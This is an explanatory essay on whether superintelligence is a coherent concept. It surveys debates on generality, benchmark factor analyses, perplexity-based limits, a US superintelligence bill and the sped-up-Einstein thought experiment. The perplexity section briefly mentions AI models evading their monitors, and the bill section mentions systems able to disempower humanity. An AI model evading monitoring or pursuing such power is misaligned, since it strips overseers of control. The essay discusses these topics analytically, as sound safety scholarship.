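Kelly's better argument is that trade-offs make such a mind impossible. Engineers can't optimise everything at once, and he thought a machine that did everything would, like a Swiss army knife, do each thing less well than a specialised machine.

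Trade-offs apply only within a given budget and level of technology. A modern phone is a better calculator, music player and camera than most of the separate gadgets people owned in 1985, though it is a worse camera than the best modern cameras. A superintelligence would only have to beat humans, whose brains aren't getting better. It would not have to beat the best specialised machine of its time at each task.

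The AI researcher François Chollet made a different objection in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is tied to a situation. A scientist who makes a discovery relies on computers, colleagues, mathematical notation and the work of earlier generations, and Chollet saw the scientist's own thinking as a small final step in a much longer process. He wrote that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence."

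This is a good reason to expect a brilliant mind on its own to achieve less than we might imagine, but it doesn't show that one mind can't be better than another. With the same library, equipment and colleagues, one researcher may still solve far more problems than another.

One of the two readers, Nick Nolan, also cited the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's view that human thinking rests on a few limited abilities, such as reasoning about objects, small numbers, shapes and other people. We think more slowly about other things and need aids such as writing. But we invented those aids, and a machine can use them too.

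In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. By this standard, a program that becomes good at chess after a hundred games is more intelligent than one that needs a million, and a language model that has read more text than any person could in a lifetime may be less intelligent than a child, even if it writes better. Bostrom's definition concerns performance, so a slow learner could still qualify as a superintelligence once it had learned enough. Learning efficiency is not a single quantity either, since a system might learn languages quickly and juggling slowly.

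### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) combine several of these objections. They reject what they call the linear model, in which AI moves up a scale from narrow systems to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. They point out that forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence need such a scale, because a graph of that growth needs a quantity on its vertical axis.

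Suppose we scored intelligence by listing every kind of mental task and giving each a weight. One set of tasks and weights might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, equally plausible set would give a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any such choice would be arbitrary. They add that humans are a poor standard of generality, because we too succeed only in a narrow range of conditions. We can't hover in mid-air, sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

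Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". The more an intelligence resembles ours, the more familiar it is, so a dog's is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI's is the strangest of all. A strange intelligence can be superhuman at one task and make absurd mistakes at the next. An image classifier might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. Critics often treat such errors as proof that a system doesn't really understand anything, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which fool people in ways that would look ridiculous to a creature immune to them. Nobody treats those illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They also warn against the opposite mistake of inferring broad ability from a high IQ test score.

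Their advice on testing seems sound, and it counts against both sides of the debate between Pinker and Aaronson. A single silly error or impressive poem from GPT-3 was weak evidence about whether language models would ever be generally capable.

They go further and propose abandoning the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. The argument is strongest against AGI. Today's AI systems and humans are like agents A and B, each better at some things, so there may be no definite date on which AI reaches "human level". The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, warns that anyone waiting for AI to become just like us first might be caught off guard by something more capable. But the argument doesn't show that superintelligence is arbitrary, because the ranking of agent C doesn't depend on the weights.

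Chilson and Schwitzgebel think agent C is unlikely to appear. They expect humans to keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from the brain's, and they cite manual dexterity and the interpretation of everyday scenes as current weaknesses of AI. This is a reasonable forecast, but a few remaining human advantages would be compatible with Bostrom's "virtually all". We can't infer from the number of dimensions how many advantages would remain, or for how long.

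### LeCun and Hassabis

Two prominent people in AI argued publicly about generality in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he considered human generality an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which he said people play much worse than machines because we don't have enough memory to explore many sequences of moves.

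Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests, but argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. He also found it more remarkable that humans had invented chess than that they played it imperfectly.

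LeCun and three colleagues responded in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al.). They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, and argue that it would not matter if they were, because people with limited time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, we feel general because we can't see our own blind spots. They write that even Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards.

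Simple arithmetic supports their point about the number of possible problems. A rule that gives a yes or no based on the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions has to cover 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of answers, so writing down a typical rule takes about a million bits. With 100 questions, it would take more memory than any brain or computer could have. But typical rules are random lists of answers that nobody needs to know. The same limit applies to every physical system, so it doesn't rule out a machine that is better than humans at the problems people care about.

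Hassabis's argument is also too weak, because a home computer from the 1980s was an approximate Turing machine and nobody thought it was generally intelligent. It was so limited because people had to write its programs, whereas a child or a modern AI model can learn from examples. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, and two of them fit this dispute well. Hassabis was talking about the ability to learn any task, while LeCun's chess example was about performing tasks well.

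LeCun and his colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that we can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They acknowledge that their definition resembles Chollet's, though they don't want to use human performance as the benchmark. They also leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, so they still face the problem of choosing weights.

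They expect specialised systems to do best, because a system with a fixed amount of computing power has less left for its main task if it also works on unrelated ones. They cite AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and conclude that an AI that does this should not also fold laundry. They concede that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common, and that a large system can contain specialised parts. Whether one large model works better than several small ones is an important question for engineers, but it matters less to anyone worried about superintelligence, since either could outperform humans.

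LeCun told an audience that he hated the term AGI but believed that machines could reach human-level intelligence, according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a LessWrong post, quotes him as acknowledging that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent," which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. One commenter on the post thought the reasonable version of LeCun's complaint was purely about terminology.

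LeCun and Hassabis still disagree about how far today's systems have come. In 2026 Hassabis said humanity was in the foothills of the singularity, according to The Decoder, while LeCun maintained that language models aren't intelligent. LeCun cited a saying adapted from the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". Proving a theorem that no human had managed to prove seems like a good example, although LeCun could reply that the models had first been trained on a great deal of mathematics.

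## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

Arguments about generality often rely on single examples, such as a game of chess or a theorem. Benchmark scores allow a broader test, because researchers can check whether the models that do best on one benchmark also do best on the others. If they do, one number can summarise most of what the benchmarks measure. But this wouldn't show that making a model better at coding will also make it better at negotiating.

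### How to find a common factor

Suppose four models take three benchmarks and get these percentages of the answers right:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Q | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| R | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| S | 80 | 60 | 80 |

The maths scores correlate at 0.8 with the coding scores and also with the image scores. Coding and images correlate at 0.6.

Principal component analysis summarises the table with a weighted sum of scores, the same way psychologists estimate g. The weights are 0.61 for maths and 0.56 for each of the others. This sum, called the first component, captures 82% of the variation and ranks the models P, Q, R, S from worst to best.

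The method then finds the best summary of what is left, which in this table is the coding score minus the image score. This captures another 13%. Q and R are good at coding for their overall level, while P and S are better with images.

Even random scores have a first component, so researchers need to know how large it would be by chance. In a procedure called parallel analysis, they generate many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real one. They keep only the real table's components that are larger than 95% of their random counterparts.

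The share of variation that the first component captures also depends on the number of benchmarks. If every pair of p benchmarks correlates at r, that share is r + (1 − r)/p. With r = 0.5, it is 60% for five benchmarks but 51% for forty. A high percentage from a few benchmarks may therefore reflect a modest correlation.

A related method, factor analysis, separates what the benchmarks share from what is specific to each. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) uses it because a principal component also includes noise from individual benchmarks. Percentages from the two methods are only roughly comparable.

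A large common factor shows that the benchmarks rank models similarly. It doesn't explain why, and it gives no information about abilities the benchmarks don't test.

### What researchers have found

Until about 2023 there were too few capable language models for this kind of analysis, according to *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). That study, one of the first, used 29 models and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The factors were not independent. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

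A larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), covered 591 models and 12 tests. It found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance in test scores, plus a smaller factor for knowledge, reading and writing.

The *ADELE technical blog*, on AI evaluation, attributes such disagreements partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests varied enough to cover human intelligence, and AI may need a different set.

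Most of the 2026 studies find one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* also retains only one factor, which accounts for as much variation as about 9.5 benchmarks. In random data, the largest factor would rarely account for more than 1.8 benchmarks' worth. The paper's second factor is small enough to be due to chance.

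*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the first factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but two further components also explain more than would be expected by chance. The best number of dimensions for predicting models' answers was sometimes two and sometimes more than three.

The highest figure, 90%, comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), but that analysis covered only 19 models and five benchmarks. One of the five was HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The paper also found that HumanEval scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge that was not among the five. Including MMLU-Pro might have lowered the 90% considerably.

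The choice of benchmarks matters in the other studies too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* presents its 75% figure partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, because ten tests that measure nearly the same thing leave other abilities untested. Developers have many tests of maths, coding and factual knowledge, but far fewer of the social skills that Bostrom included in his 1998 definition of superintelligence.

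### Epoch's index and what it leaves out

The research group Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hardly any model has been tested on all 41, and old benchmarks stop being useful once every new model gets nearly full marks. Epoch therefore uses the models tested on more than one benchmark to put the benchmarks on a common scale. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is harder, and doing well on it raises a model's index by more. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

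Scores on different benchmarks correlate well enough to make such an index useful. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what remains in benchmark scores after removing general capability. The first component, which represents general capability, captured about half the variance, less than in the studies above. Epoch used more benchmarks, and they were more varied. The figure is also approximate, because Epoch filled in missing scores with estimates from similar cases.

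The second component was only just larger than chance would produce, but it had a recognisable pattern. Models at one end were unusually good at tasks that require a long series of actions, such as operating a computer or doing office work in a simulated company. They were unusually bad at answering questions about videos, predicting simple physical events from pictures, and solving the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a collection of advanced maths problems. These abilities fit a single scale worst. Epoch named the component "Claudiness" because the five models at this end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five at the other end were all from OpenAI.

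Epoch thinks Anthropic made its models this way on purpose, by concentrating on software agents. The weaknesses may not last, and AI systems have since proved new theorems. But two models with the same index score can have quite different strengths.

People fit the scale even less well than Claude does. Almost anyone can predict from a picture of a ramp where a ball will roll, but almost nobody can answer graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The language models of 2025 could often answer the science questions but not predict the ball's path. An index that ranks benchmarks by their difficulty for models therefore has no obvious place for "human level".

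The index also has no natural unit. The EA Forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where the step from 130 to 140 need not be the same size as the step from 140 to 150 because the gaps depend on the statistical model's assumptions.

### One ability, or more of everything?

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Release date could similarly produce correlations between AI models' abilities. Developers usually give newer models more computation, better data and more post-training, and each of these could improve many separate abilities at once. Epoch AI acknowledges that models released years apart "differ on almost any task", which makes the correlations higher.

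The four imaginary models show how this can mislead. Suppose P and Q came out in 2023, and R and S in 2026. In both years, the model that was better at coding was worse with images. Yet across all four models, coding and image scores correlate at 0.6, only because the 2026 models are better at both. A developer who expected more training on coding to improve a model's performance with images would be relying on a correlation produced by the passage of time.

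Size can be only part of the explanation. In the study of 591 models, the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model's network) explained only about 25% of the variation in the general factor, and further increases in size were associated with smaller gains. But size is a rough measure of progress, because developers have also learned to get more out of a network of a given size.

Epoch describes two possible worlds, and scores on different tasks rise together in both. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so developers can only improve them all together. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

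The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else, as we would expect in the contingent world. Early language models, by contrast, learned to predict ordinary web text and soon beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Epoch considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, since focusing on software agents didn't make Claude exceptional at advanced maths. It considers developers' spending on training data for particular industries better evidence, because they would have less reason to buy that data if one underlying ability determined performance across tasks. The spending is still inconclusive, because training on one industry's problems might help with others.

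A better test would be a benchmark for an unusual task that no developer had trained for. If its scores still followed the general factor, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual.

The truth is probably a mixture, since neither extreme fits both AlphaGo and the early language models. Bostrom's kind of superintelligence could exist in either world, because a rich enough developer could pay to develop every ability separately. But which world we live in matters for Good's intelligence explosion, since in the contingent world a machine that became brilliant at designing AI would still need separate training in politics.

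### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed using a single measure to set limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

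Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called it their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not specify where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post.

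To calculate perplexity, developers give a model text it hasn't seen. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. If p is always 1/10, the log-perplexity is 2.30 and the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If p is always 1/2, the log-perplexity is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2. Lower numbers are better. Developers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, because they measure it after the main training run and before post-training.

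Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that AI developers use many techniques, but these mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a huge amount of text. This is close to Epoch's deep world. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). He added that he didn't know what they would be. So even if he is right that better prediction brings new abilities, we can't tell from log-perplexity which ones to prepare for.

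Pachocki also published log-perplexity measurements for 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. However, OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase, and equal falls in log-perplexity do not necessarily bring equal gains in ability.

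Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss "an excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a model will be after its main training run. But he thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which developers reward a model for successful answers or actions.

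oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, gives some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI models, with scores on a capability index called AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of these at predicting text, but o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, but their index scores differed by more than 15 points. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. These figures are a serious problem for a limit based on perplexity alone. They also count against the simplest version of the deep world, in which better prediction is the only way to become more capable.

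Kaplan's second complaint was that developers can change the number without changing what a model can do, for example by altering the format of the test. Davidmanheim had already pointed out a related problem with comparing companies, which is that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, and this lowers the average for each token. Suppose the values of −ln(p) for a passage add up to 12. A company that divides the passage into 10 tokens gets a log-perplexity of 1.2, and one that divides it into 15 gets 0.8, although both models predicted the passage equally well. Kaplan accepts that companies can compare only the slopes of their curves.

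He also warned that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He studied downloadable models that reason step by step before answering. Among models with the same perplexity, Epoch's index still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, limiting perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that this result would hold for those models, especially if a limit gave companies a reason to put all their effort into post-training.

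Kaplan would rather combine several measures than rely on perplexity. They include overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This is more sensible, since a model could become much better at evading its monitors without getting better at predicting text. None of these measures would by itself show how far a system had exceeded people. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts a text, so someone would still have to decide which value counts as too far above human ability.

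### A definition in law

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

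The first definition is much less demanding than Bostrom's and closer to AGI, because a system only has to match humans, and only in a broad range of tasks. It is also hard to apply because the abilities of AI systems are so uneven. A model that programs and does mathematics better than nearly everyone might already qualify, even if it does very badly at other things. The summary doesn't specify how many tasks make a broad range, or whether the model has to match an average person or an expert.

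The second definition concerns power, so it could cover a system with modest intelligence and access to the right machinery, and might not cover a brilliant one with no way to act.

The bill also bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "precursor" trait. It defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this part would outlaw systems already in use. The first trait listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to hack into computers. In their press release, Sanders and Casar described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to hack into computers.

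The objection is correct if the sponsors' description of today's models is accurate. The sponsors might not mind, since they want to pause advanced AI development anyway. But the ban on precursors also covers possession, and even reckless violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. A developer would need to know in advance which traits are illegal, but almost any improvement in AI "could lead to" superintelligence.

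## Would a mind that thinks a thousand times faster be superintelligent?

Speed is easier to measure than intelligence because we don't have to choose benchmarks or decide how to weight them. If two minds have the same thoughts in the same order, and one takes a thousandth of the time, it is a thousand times faster. Aaronson relied on this in 2022 when he offered Pinker a sped-up Einstein instead of a definition of superintelligence.

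### Einstein in a simulated study

Aaronson imagined an AI that says whatever Einstein would say in a given situation but thinks a thousand times faster. Given everything Einstein knew about physics in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. The estimate of a few days is about right, since Einstein took roughly ten years to get from special to general relativity, and a thousandth of that is just under four days. In a year, the AI would have all the thoughts Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his peak.

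The AI could work by simulating Einstein's brain, neuron by neuron. Nobody knows the detailed structure of that brain, but Aaronson only needed the simulation to be possible in principle. That possibility follows from the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of computation. If that view is right, a computer that carries out the same computation as the brain will have the same thoughts, and a faster computer will have them sooner. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while the switches in a computer chip can change billions of times a second, so a large speed-up is at least plausible.

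A brain also needs something to think about. Aaronson put his Einstein in a comfortable simulated study, where he could talk to living physicists and propose experiments for them to do. Einstein would find the wait excruciating, because a one-day experiment would feel like nearly three years. One commenter doubted that a study was enough, because the real Einstein may have got some of his ideas from things he happened to see or do. If so, the computer would have to simulate much more of the world.

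Aaronson then added simulations of von Neumann, Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all equally fast and able to work with thousands of copies of themselves and one another. He thought the simulations would soon dominate the world's intellectual life, leaving the original humans little to do except understand and apply their work. He accepted that the simulations would still have limited ability to manipulate the physical world.

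Aaronson could have imagined a mind better than Einstein's at finding theories, but a sceptic might have replied that no such mind is possible, which nobody can say about Einstein's. Pinker pointed out that current AI learns in a very different way from Einstein. That doesn't damage Aaronson's example, because he didn't expect engineers to build AI by copying brains, but it does mean that the example is no guide to what they will build.

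### A genius at physics

Pinker's next objection was that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s Einstein wrote that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, which Pinker considered neither prescient nor practical. Bertrand Russell, another genius, wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear attack unless it submitted to a world government. Pinker saw no reason to call a machine superintelligent just because it could give advice like this in seconds.

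Mateus Araújo, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, replied that a superintelligence doesn't have to be perfect in every field, and that discovering relativity in a couple of hours would be enough for him. That alone would not meet Bostrom's definition, which covers far more than physics. A sped-up Einstein might write no better novels than the original. Another commenter, Joshua Zelinsky, pointed out that the full group, with Austen and the others, comes much closer to meeting the definition.

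Ernest Davis imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atomic theory and Darwinian evolution. Speeding this man up a thousandfold would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs. Davis concluded that speed has little to do with genius. He accepted that Einstein, sped up as much, would have finished general relativity within a week, but he doubted that anyone could know how much more Einstein would have achieved.

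Einstein's career gives some support to this doubt, because he spent much of his later life on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Aaronson admitted that Einstein might not have achieved much more even with a thousand years at his peak and access to all modern knowledge. But he called this a radical position that needs an argument, and he seems right. Davis's example shows that speed can't make up for a lack of talent, but not that it adds little to talent. Still, a thousand copies of Einstein would probably be less useful than a thousand different physicists, since the copies might all get stuck on the same unified theory.

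### Shortcuts through an exponential search

Pinker also argued that speed does little to help find scientific theories, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. He thought a thousandfold speed-up would be "a rounding error" in the time it takes to find a correct one.

Suppose a theory consists of a series of yes-or-no choices, and scientists can only try every combination. Each extra choice doubles the number of combinations. If an ordinary scientist can try all the combinations of 60 choices in a 40-year career, one who works a thousand times faster can manage only about 70 choices in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But the fast scientist would finish the original 60 in about two weeks, so the speed-up is a substantial advantage if the theory we want is within range.

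Aaronson mainly answered that Pinker had switched examples. Einstein was extraordinarily good at finding shortcuts through the space of possible theories instead of searching it blindly, and the simulation would be equally good at this before anyone sped it up.

Suppose that good judgement rules out so many options that an average of only 1.1 remain at each step. A search of 60 steps then has about 300 combinations, compared with more than a billion billion for the blind search. A thousandfold speed-up allows about 72 extra steps instead of ten. Pinker was right that the quality of a search can matter far more than its speed, but the simulated Einstein has both good judgement and speed.

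Other critics argue against superhuman AI in general on the grounds that problems get exponentially harder as they get larger. The pseudonymous writer Gwern sets out their argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The critics hold that most important tasks belong to classes of problem that quickly become intractable with size, so even the best mind can solve only slightly larger problems than we can. The slightly greater rewards it gains make little difference in the long run. They conclude that AI systems will change little, even taken together.

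Gwern thinks every one of these steps is doubtful. The mathematical results usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and people can often make do with approximate solutions or easier cases. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is a standard example of an intractable problem, yet researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. For 1,904,711 cities around the world, they found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

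Complexity theory also deliberately ignores how fast a particular machine is. A maze may become exponentially harder as it grows, but that difficulty is a property of the maze, and one solver can still be a hundred times faster than another.

Small advantages can have large effects too. Chess is just as complex for a program as it is for Magnus Carlsen, but in 2016 the best program had a rating 476 points above his highest ever. Gwern calculates that it would win about 94% of games against Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8% of five-game matches.

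Brains may be another case where returns diminish but the consequences are still large. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. Gwern remarks that cats are not as good at catching mice as their elevenfold advantage in neurons might suggest. Yet humans, with about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, have transformed the planet and driven many other species to extinction.

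Hardness is still relevant. Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that computational complexity is a more reliable basis than intelligence for judging what AI can and can't do. It is certainly better defined. But to use it against a particular forecast, someone has to show that the task requires an exact solution to a hard case, which is rarely true outside cryptography and mathematics.

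### Waiting for the world

Pinker's last objection was that science depends on experiments as well as thinking. Scientists who thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait for data from particle accelerators and clinical trials, so scientific progress would speed up by less than a factor of a thousand.

How much it would speed up science depends on how much of the work is thinking. If that share is p, and only the thinking gets a thousand times faster, the overall speed-up is:

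1 / ((1 − p) + p/1000)

Computer engineers use the same formula, Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it.

| Share of the work that is thinking | Overall speed-up | Time for a ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 2 | 5 years |
| 90% | about 10 | 1 year |
| 99% | about 91 | 40 days |
| 100% | 1,000 | just under 4 days |

If half the time on a project is spent waiting for experiments, even an infinitely fast thinker can only double the project's speed. For example, astronomers had to wait for a solar eclipse to test Einstein's prediction of how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight. They first confirmed it during the eclipse of 1919, and thinking faster would not have made that eclipse happen sooner.

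The formula assumes that the experiments stay the same, but a faster thinker might need fewer of them. If half the work was waiting for experiments and better planning made half of them unnecessary, the overall speed-up would be about 4 instead of 2. A fast thinker might also get more out of existing data. Araújo argued that the physics behind special relativity was available by 1862, 43 years before Einstein published the theory. That date may be too early, because physicists had less reason to doubt the old theory of light before experiments in the 1880s failed to detect the ether that was supposed to carry light.

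In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, treats this as a question about economics. More intelligence is of little use when something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He therefore proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Amodei is far more optimistic about AI than Pinker, but he agrees that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust".

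Amodei lists five limits. One is the speed of things in the outside world, such as cells, animals, hardware and conversations with people. Another is a lack of data. Particle physicists already have plenty of ingenious theories, and he isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do much better until somebody built a bigger accelerator.

In chaotic systems, small measurement errors grow exponentially, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict them. If the errors double every day, measurements that are a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about ten days.

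The last two limits are physical laws, such as the speed of light, and human constraints, such as legal requirements and people's reluctance to change their habits. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of the limits over time, but not around physical laws. For example, a test-tube experiment could replace one on animals. However fast it thinks, a mind could also lack the authority or trust it needs to act on its ideas.

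### The view from inside

In Aaronson's example, only the thinkers speed up and the rest of the world stays slow. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers speeding up an entire simulated society, including its buildings, clocks and laboratories. The inhabitants would notice a change only if they could see our world, and then we would seem slower to them but no less intelligent.

From the outside, we could for a while record what the faster minds did and study it in slow motion, though we would fall further and further behind. Later our instruments would be too slow to record them. Even a perfect recording might look like random noise, because an advanced society would probably compress its information, and perfectly compressed data has no visible patterns. Hutter concludes that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion, and that possibly neither the faster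 minds nor outside observers would see an intelligence explosion.

If only the thinker speeds up, the result is more like intelligence. While a person talks for ten seconds, a mind that is a thousand times faster has nearly three hours to prepare its reply. Speed may matter a lot in persuasion, since AI systems lose their edge over expert humans when they have to work at human speed. But the faster mind also receives less new information per hour of thinking, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to what it can do with the information it has. For example, three hours of thought would not help it predict a coin toss, though they would help it greatly in choosing a chess move.

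Hutter also asks whether a program is more intelligent than another if it gives the same answers faster. The faster program would score higher on an exam with a strict time limit, but the two would tie if time were unlimited. He thinks the difference between people and dogs is of another kind, because we are more intelligent without being faster.

Some critics conclude that "super" describes a machine's equipment and not its intelligence. On this view, speed, memory and the ability to copy itself let a machine do more of the same kind of thinking, so they would prefer to call it "super-equipped". They add that people could understand anything it discovered, given enough time and a good enough explanation.

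This accurately describes the sped-up Einstein, because Aaronson designed him to think exactly as Einstein did. It doesn't follow that every possible machine would be like him. To show that it would, the critics would have to prove that human thinking already includes every useful kind of thinking, and the difference between people and dogs makes this hard to assume.

"Enough time" may also be more than anyone has. Gwern imagines an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks. It might eventually understand human civilisation, but no such ant will exist, and most of the understanding would be in the notebooks. A physicist who had to read a thousand years of Einstein's notes would have a milder version of the same problem.

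Under Bostrom's definition, a machine that greatly outperforms people is superintelligent whether it does so through better equipment or a better way of thinking. The distinction may matter more for safety. If the danger is mainly speed, the main concern is ordinary mistakes that spread before anyone can intervene, as in the stock market crash of May 2010. People could reduce that danger by slowing a system down or restricting what it can do, without understanding reasoning more advanced than their own.

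### Ten thousand mathematicians

Nobody has simulated Einstein, but in September 2026 a large group of AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which people had failed to solve for about 90 years. The question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, if a smooth force acts on it.

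OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how they did it. The company ran many copies of a new internal model as agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. Staff asked some groups to prove that singularities never form and others to prove that they can. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Staff gave this solution to the Navier–Stokes agents, moved more agents onto the problem and used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups.

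A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

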